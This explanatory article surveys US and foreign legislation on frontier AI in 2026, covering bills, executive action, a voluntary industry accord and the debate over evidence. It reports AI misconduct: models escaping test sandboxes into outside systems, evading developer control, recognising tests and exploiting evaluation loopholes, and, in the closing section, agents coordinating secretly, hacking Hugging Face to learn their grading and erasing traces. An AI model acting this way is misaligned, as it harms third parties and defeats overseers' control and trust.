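# Whether and how legislation can address the risks of advanced AI

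## What the dispute is about

Legislation on advanced AI puts legal duties on the companies that build the most capable models, to protect the public from the harm those models could do. By December 2026, the European Union, South Korea and California had such laws in force. The United States Congress had enacted none, although most of the leading developers are American. Its members had three major bills to consider, and they had to decide whether these companies need binding rules, which rules would work, and whether to vote right away or wait for better evidence.

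Developers release stronger models every few months, so a slow legislature may end up regulating models that nobody uses any more, while a hasty one may write its mistakes into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious federal bills: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest but say its biggest problem is time. The Commerce Secretary would almost at once gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, which would be mid-2028 even if the president signed the bill in January 2027. All three bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, just as Democrats take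 control, so the sponsors will have to start again.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a journey, whereas older systems each did one job. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models broadly. The Act applies to models that show "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, with extra duties for those that carry systemic risk.

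American lawmakers target a narrower group, which they define by computing power. California's SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. A machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same threshold, and the count includes later rounds of training that adjust a model's behaviour, which makes it harder for a company to stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

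*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) instead defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for computing power. This definition is more closely tied to the danger, but it is harder to apply. Before training starts, a company can estimate how many computing operations it will use, but it cannot be sure what the finished model will be able to do.

Catastrophic risk, in these laws, means the risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Under the FRONTIER Act it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

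- It gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and the help is not publicly available.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that people can already find elsewhere does not count, and neither does a fall in share prices.

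Fifty people is a much lower threshold than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Qiao and colleagues reserve the term for harm that is widespread, hard to reverse and possibly a threat to humanity's survival. A legislator who thinks human extinction is far-fetched could still vote for a law that uses Congress's proposed definition of catastrophic risk.

The single-incident condition, by contrast, narrows the definition. A model that helped thousands of fraudsters steal small sums would probably fall outside it, whatever the total. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out, in a comparison with state laws, that the bill's June 2026 predecessor, the draft Great American AI Act, lacked this condition. The sponsors added it in July.

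The July bill allows some risk. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. A very useful model may therefore lawfully pose more danger than a less useful one.

### The risks behind the proposals

People may use a model to build a weapon or attack computer systems. Developers may also lose control of a model, which could then act against their wishes and resist correction or shutdown. Schwab and colleagues cite nineteen cases of unauthorized action that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded across ten test runs. Other harms are already occurring, including job losses, chatbot conversations that endanger children, and automated decisions that discriminate against applicants for work or credit.

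These groups do not divide neatly over present and future dangers. Qiao and colleagues count criminal misuse, false information and failures of critical systems among the risks that already do considerable harm. They also think nobody yet understands well what would trigger a catastrophe, and they recommend tests before release, with limits fixed in advance, for harm that could be irreversible.

Members of Congress have mostly put the two concerns into different bills. The Future of Privacy Forum counted five major federal proposals on chatbots alone, separate from the bills on frontier models. The June draft, however, combined rules on catastrophic risk with a requirement that employers give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor.

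### What makes a rule binding

A binding law is a rule that the state can enforce with penalties or court orders. Governments often publish AI policies that are not binding. Schwab and colleagues reviewed twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

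The American debate depends on the differences between four instruments. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. An agency rule fills in the details of a statute and also binds companies, but the agency can act only within the authority the statute grants.

The FRONTIER Act of July combines the two. Congress would require large developers to publish a safety framework, a document on how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do when they find them. An Under Secretary of Commerce would then have 180 days to issue regulations setting the minimum contents of every framework. Federal agencies must generally publish a proposal and consider public comments before issuing such a rule. The Under Secretary could also raise the computing threshold by regulation but could not lower it, so Congress would have to amend the statute if smaller models became dangerous.

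An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. It cannot create new penalties for companies unless a statute gives the president that power. A voluntary commitment is a company's promise, which it can usually drop without penalty.

President Trump's order of June 2026 belongs with these last two instruments. It asked developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day government review, but they could decline without being fined. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the order an important step but argued that the country also needed a statute. Their June draft set fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate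 violation.

Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat and a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, bases her case for a statute on this difference. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), she said that companies currently write their own rules, and that under her bill Americans' safety would never depend "on a company's promise".

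### Laws and bills in early December 2026

| Law or bill | Place | Date | Sponsor or enacting body | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union | 2024 | European Parliament and Council | In force; duties start in stages |
| AI Basic Act | South Korea | December 2024 | National Assembly | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 53 | California | September 2025 | State legislature | In force since January 2026 |
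| RAISE Act | New York | December 2025 | State legislature | Enacted |
| AISMA (SB 315) | Illinois | May 2026 | State legislature | Passed; awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | United States | 4 June 2026 | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | Discussion draft; forerunner of the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | United States | 23 July 2026; revised 19 November | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan; revision by Trahan | July bill referred to two House committees; revision not enacted |
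| Sanders–Casar bill | United States | 23 September 2026 | Sen. Sanders and Rep. Casar | Not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act | United States | Outline 19 November 2026; text 2 December | Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | United States | 3 December 2026 | Sen. Schiff | Introduced |

A discussion draft is a text that legislators publish for comment before they introduce a bill. An introduced bill goes to a committee, then to a vote of the full chamber, then to the other chamber and the president. Most bills stop early. Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

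The FRONTIER Act has changed more than once. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that displaced state AI laws. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its model Mythos. The two published the June draft to collect criticism, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), and they received a lot of it. In a statement from Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who backed both versions, credited researchers and civil society groups with the improvements in the July bill.

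LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors for that bill, three from each party. In November Trahan published a revision as a section-by-section summary, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. Obernolte had not formally signed on to the revision by early December, though Trahan said they were still talking. That left the SAFE AI Act as the only one of the three current proposals with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

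### Five positions

Some people would rather rely on existing law and voluntary action, because they expect strict rules to slow American companies and weaken them against foreign rivals. The White House leaned this way in June 2026, when *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that it was sceptical of any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies.

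Others would start with transparency laws that require companies to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but do not set safety standards. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed, follows this model. Newsom argued that California could protect its communities while its AI industry continued to thrive (TechBriefly, 2025).

Supporters of government-set standards want officials to decide what counts as safe enough and, under stricter proposals, to approve each model before its release. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) argues from the example of social media, where he believes Congress failed by leaving private companies to regulate themselves.

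Supporters of liability want developers to pay for the harm their models cause, which would give companies a financial reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, has put this idea into the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The last group would limit or ban further development, arguing that rules about release come too late if a company has already built a system nobody can control. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies took a mild form of this position by signing *Pacing the Frontier*. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes the statement as supporting an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

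Many people hold more than one of these positions. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy combine four of them in one bill, the SAFE AI Act, which includes safety frameworks and incident reports, government-set standards, and liability. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who want the power to slow the development of AI models, include chief executives and chief scientists of companies building those models.

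Positions also shift. The White House offered a voluntary review in June, but by December it had set frontier developers a deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues remark that Schiff's approval requirement would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. Schiff and the administration still differ on whether the practice needs a statute to keep companies from refusing and later presidents from ending it.

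## Voluntary commitments and executive orders as alternatives to law

Whether a statute is needed depends on how much companies will do voluntarily and how much a president can make them do without Congress. The United States tried both approaches in 2026. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary review of new models, and ten days later his Commerce Department used a power meant for exports to force one off the market. In September six companies promised him that they would police themselves.

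### Why companies may do too little on their own

The argument for law begins with externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than those who cause them, as with pollution. A developer collects the revenue from a model, but if the model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the cost. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster's damage equals its assets or is ten times larger. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Investors can weigh that risk against their returns, but everyone else bears it without sharing in the returns.

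By the autumn of 2026, some of these harms were already falling on outsiders. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Competition adds to the problem. If one developer spends three extra months on testing, its rivals can release first and take its customers. Every chief executive might want all developers to test for longer, yet be unwilling to go first. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, blames these "race dynamics" for developers' unsafe decisions, "whose costs are borne by the American people". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed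 accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote him as saying that only liability, regulation and a change in those dynamics would reduce the harm.

Customers and voters might still punish a careless company if they could recognize one, but mostly they cannot. A developer may work with a model for months before release, and its staff see failed tests and near misses that nobody else hears about. A business that buys the model can tell whether it writes good software, but has little chance of finding out whether it would help someone design a virus.

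The argument has limits, because a company also suffers when its product fails in public. On 28 September OpenAI gave up revenue by halting the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". But Basu relates that the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI seems to have become more careful once its failures were public. Reputation starts to matter at that point, which would be too late if the failure were a catastrophe.

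### The case for voluntary action

Companies can move faster than legislatures. A developer can change its tests the same week it finds a problem. The first deadlines under the September accord fall three months after signing, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment.

Voluntary commitments are also easier to change than laws. According to Mascellino, the six signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If a test stops being informative because models have learned to recognize it, the signatories can replace it at their next meeting. If the test were required by law, Congress would have to amend the statute or an agency would have to reopen the regulation.

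Voluntary commitments also draw on developers' expertise. The people who train a model usually know best where it fails, and a regulator starting from nothing would have to hire them or learn from them. Shri Narayanan, a computer engineer at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom that innovation needs. Narayanan argued that innovation also produces better ways to make models safe, so a rule that slows research could slow safety research too.

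The argument from developers' expertise is weaker for weapons, because a developer may understand its model well and still not know which piece of information a weapons programme lacks. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI lists things the federal government has that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence. OpenAI treats the existing voluntary commitments and its work with CAISI as a basis for that framework, and it wants the larger choices to be made through democratic processes.

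Others would be happy with voluntary action alone. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reported that founders and venture capitalists at San Francisco's Tech Week were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. Their delight is weak evidence about safety, since light rules are good for their businesses.

### How earlier promises turned out

The best-studied precedent is the set of voluntary commitments that the Biden White House began collecting from AI companies in 2023. Sixteen companies eventually made eight promises, including to have outsiders test their models and to protect unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures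 against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. The companies averaged a little over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

A company could score zero on weight security and still guard its weights well, because the researchers could score only public behaviour and a company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it. But outsiders could not tell whether the weights were well guarded, so the promise gave the public little assurance. The scores are also out of date, because the companies' models and practices have changed a good deal since.

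Safety frameworks are the newer form of voluntary promise, although some states now require them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, but found that evidence on how well the frameworks work in practice was still limited. They may do a lot of good, but a legislator cannot point to them as a proven substitute for law.

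Another difficulty, which averages obscure, is that the least careful developer may determine how safe the public is. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of xAI. Its founder, Elon Musk, often warns of existential risk from superintelligence, yet xAI describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms, with much less detail than its competitors publish. If one company's model can help someone build a weapon, other companies' precautions do not protect the victims.

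### The accord of 29 September 2026

President Trump responded to the summer's hacking incidents with another set of promises. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures.

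The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino lists:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
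- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The arrangement is sensible, and large companies manage their finances in much the same way. But the accord sets no limit on a model's capabilities and specifies no test result that would stop a release. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

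*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the day to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Earlier that month, Vance had called the companies' own requests for regulation a "Trojan horse", according to *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026). One good reason for such suspicion is that compliance costs weigh less on a large company than on a small one, so an established developer can gain from strict rules that keep new rivals out. But Vance also called for Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China, according to *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (IANS, 2026).

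The signatories also wrote that it may "over time" make sense to turn the steps into laws and regulations. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The promises initially had no deadlines. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force, chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, met the six companies and agreed on some. Under the schedule set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

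The companies will hire their auditors a month before the audit standards are due, and they will write those standards themselves. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. How much an audit can establish depends on who chooses and pays the auditor and what the auditor may see, and the accord leaves most of those decisions to the companies.

The accord also sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding", which amounts to admitting that no court will enforce it. A company that failed to hire an auditor by 31 December would face only embarrassment, though one that falsely claimed to have commissioned an audit might break general laws against deceiving customers or investors.

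The risk of embarrassment gives the companies some reason to cooperate, and public dates increase that risk. They also have reason to fear the administration, because in June they saw what it could do to a developer whose model worried officials.

### The June order

Trump used an executive order in December 2025 to resist state AI laws. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos the following April turned his officials' attention to safety. Bullock writes that some of them even discussed mandatory licensing modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, welcomed the news in a statement as "a recognition that Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House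 working group on AI*).

According to Defense One (2026), an earlier outline of the order included a request that developers give 90 days' access to their models before public release, and the administration dropped a more demanding version after companies complained of overregulation. Trump signed the milder version on 2 June.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a review that included a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer could ask whether its model qualified and, if it did, could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The government and the developer would together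 choose which partners got early access, so that hospitals, banks and utilities could repair their systems before attackers had the same tool.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was a mediocre hacker might never qualify.

The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, and the administration kept it private. Fortune (2026) reported that companies that publish their model weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would move to competitors whose models seemed to have government approval. Developers may also have to restrict their own employees' access to a model during the review, though outsiders cannot confirm this while the text stays secret. Such a restriction would address the use of unreleased models inside the companies that built them, a risk that many earlier proposals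 missed.

To reassure the industry, Trump's order also provided that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This provision limits only the powers that come from that section, and does not stop an agency from using a power that Congress gave it in another law.

### Export controls on Fable 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for anyone who was not a US national, including those living in the United States. Bullock writes that in practice the order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public altogether.

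The government published neither the order nor its reasons. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about reported methods of jailbreaking the models (getting around their safeguards against misuse). Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. Under that Act, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly used these notices, known as "is informed" letters, to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Before the directive, it had never used this power against every foreign national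 at once.

The controls lasted 18 days. In late June the administration let a group of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said vaguely that the government had spent the time making sure of the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

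On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and Altman presented the restriction to users as bad news. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues from this sequence that the review is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank warns that a president with secret criteria could favour a friendly company, or give one political party early access to a model before an election, but it does not claim that either has happened. The administration was, however, already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, which made it harder to believe that officials had judged the model on its merits alone.

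Bullock objects that the government was apparently taken by surprise and used powers that nobody had designed for AI and that may not have applied. He also objects that Anthropic had no due process, meaning fair notice of the case against it and a proper chance to answer. He does not say that the government was wrong to act.

The details support him. The "is informed" power concerns weapons of mass destruction, and it is far from clear that a minor jailbreak qualifies. Export law also sorts users by nationality, although an American criminal with a jailbroken model is as dangerous as a foreign one. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the usual federal rules on public notice and court review, so Anthropic would have had few grounds to challenge an order. If a court did strike one down, the government could lose its only way to intervene during an emergency.

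One argument for executive action is that only the executive can act within days. Access to Fable 5 ended on the date of the directive, while Congress has spent the months since on draft legislation. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the episode, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

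That seems the right way to settle the disagreement. The need for speed is a reason to let the executive decide when to use an emergency power, but Congress can write the rules for its use in advance, as the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act propose. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Even with a statute, officials might have to improvise when a danger its drafters never imagined falls outside its terms, but until Congress passes one, they have to improvise every time.

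### The coalition letter of 16 September

Two weeks before the accord, twenty organizations and five individuals had written to the Senate leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, asking for something firmer. One signatory, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), published the letter. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media signed it, as did the Future of Life Institute and other groups that work on catastrophic risk. The Institute for Family Studies, better known for its work on marriage and children, also signed.

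The signatories pointed to the summer's incidents and to several whistleblowers' accounts, and set out three demands as the minimum for any federal law:

1. The government, and not the companies, must have the power to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
2. Companies must submit to independent evaluations of their models and of how they develop them, including before they use a model internally.
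3. Federal rules must be a floor, so that states remain free to add stricter ones.

One of the signatories' main reasons was that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do. That is an overstatement, because California has required published safety frameworks since January, and much of what the signatories knew about the summer's incidents came from the companies' own disclosures. Their claim that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" is better supported.

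The accord did not meet the first demand, because the companies set their own standards. It partly met the second, since each company is to bring in an outside auditor, but a company can decline to do so without penalty. The signatories could not meet the third, because only Congress can decide how much room a federal statute leaves to the states.

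## Which risks come first and how much evidence a law needs

The groups behind the September letter asked for the same law for different reasons. Consumer Reports works mostly on products that cheat or injure people now, while the Future of Life Institute campaigns against AI systems that could escape human control. Legislators who listen to both face disagreements over which harms deserve their time and whether to act before anyone has proved that a harm will occur. These disagreements are separate, though people often confuse them. One senator could believe catastrophic risk is the most important subject in politics and still want better evidence before voting, while another could put chatbots that endanger children first and want to restrict them immediately on thin evidence.

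### Catastrophic risks and present harms

People who put catastrophic risk first argue that a catastrophe would be larger than other AI harms and could be permanent. A fraud victim can sue, and Congress can repair a bad rule on hiring software, but nobody can undo a pandemic or easily take back control from a system that resists shutdown. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the scenario they fear most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI faster than people can understand or contain. Because such a disaster has never happened, there are also no victims to lobby for preventing it.

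The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media start from harms people already suffer. Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* mentions surveillance and the often miserable working conditions of the people who label training data. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that work on such problems would also reduce the chance of a larger catastrophe, so nobody needs to make extinction a global priority. Grossman's *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (2026) calls AI's problems "widespread and multiplying" but denies that any of them involves "a digital demon that kills us all".

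The evidence is better for present harms than for future ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, but relied on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future capabilities. The gap is smaller than this suggests, because although criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, the report says that systematic data on how often this happens and how severe it is remain limited.

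Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, do not fully accept either agenda. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but did not resemble a separate species. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand misuse and recover from it, to nonproliferation, which keeps dangerous capabilities in a few trusted hands. In May 2026 they wrote for the institute that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. The protection is gone if one developer publishes its model's weights or a thief copies them, whereas a hospital that has repaired its software is safer no matter who has the model. They warned that governments that neglect resilience will have to resort to harsher, less effective measures.

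Resilience may come too slowly, though, since hospitals take years to replace their systems. Bengio and colleagues could not say whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. Resilience also does little about a model that escapes inside its developer's network, where the public has no defences to strengthen. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on Substack, oliviahelens objects that AI may differ too much from earlier technologies for the comparison to hold, and considers governance and alignment research urgent.

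The agendas conflict most directly over who may have a powerful model. A ban on publishing model weights would keep some capabilities from terrorists, but it would also leave the technology with a few companies whose power worries the AI Now Institute. The agendas also conflict over definitions. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to self-harm would fall far short of the July FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe.

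Other rules could serve everyone if Congress drafted them broadly. A duty to report incidents would help parents as well as biosecurity experts if it covered injuries to individual users. Software that withstands an AI-assisted attack also withstands the ransomware that criminals already use. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* offers common political ground by arguing that, whether or not extinction is likely, AI clearly risks other catastrophic harms and private companies hold too much power over the outcome. In 2025, a commentator for Brookings suggested a different compromise, in which policymakers would spend most of their time on more urgent risks while learning to understand the existential one. In the summer of 2026, some of the risks on the longer list became urgent too.

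### The evidence dilemma

Whichever harms they put first, legislators have to decide how much evidence they need. They face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities change quickly but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Legislators who act too early may entrench a useless or harmful rule, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

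Waiting may not produce the evidence either. Models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. Assessments also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues, who used evidence published before December 2025, wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control with no clear way to regain it. Within months of publication, hundreds of AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI. OpenAI could still shut them down, so the statement was not exactly wrong, but it would not have prepared a legislator for the incident.

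Supporters of "evidence-based AI policy" have worried more about acting too early. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in 2024, he said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and sixteen co-authors wrote in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse.

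Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote all three and reply that requiring strong evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from ever emerging. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the product without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. A good safety record can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its tenth launch. And industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues set a 1965 statement to Congress about tobacco beside a 2024 letter about AI and invite readers to guess which is which. They also point out that Bommasani's article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies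 that regulation might affect.

The tobacco comparison fits only partly, because tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while several AI developers publicly warn about the dangers of theirs. Undisclosed interests are a reason to read an argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding a release. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register a model, assess its risks or report an incident. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen goals for process regulation. By their count, the United States had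 fully met only one in February 2025, by having a government institute that studies AI risks.

Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", since at worst a company fills in unnecessary forms. That is fair for registration, but less obviously so for outside risk assessments, which are also on the list and could delay a release. Another objection is that the information will lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen because the information persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not avoid learning about risks to prevent that.

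By the summer of 2025 the two sides had moved closer. In July Bommasani and a larger group that included Narayanan proposed that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also recommended "if-then" rules, in which a government decides in advance what it will do if certain evidence appears. Legislators can then agree on how to respond if a test shows that a model helps a novice build a weapon, even if they disagree about whether that will ever happen.

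They could still disagree about what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) includes theoretical prediction, simulation and historical comparison as well as observed harm. A legislator who accepts that definition can act on a well-supported forecast, while one who insists on observed harm has to wait until someone is harmed, as someone was in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in

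OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. METR, an evaluator that investigated the case, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and tried to erase traces of their actions, according to *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026). *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation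 for American Innovation, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told the FBI about the attack without knowing who was behind it.

The break-in gave supporters of a law an example of harm to an outsider. It happened while the agents were still in testing, a stage that most proposals had overlooked. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, one expert told CBS News that events inside frontier companies now clearly affect everyone outside them. Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, concluded that Congress should regulate internal training and testing as well as release. He noted that METR and its partner Redwood Research could examine only what OpenAI allowed, on OpenAI's timetable.

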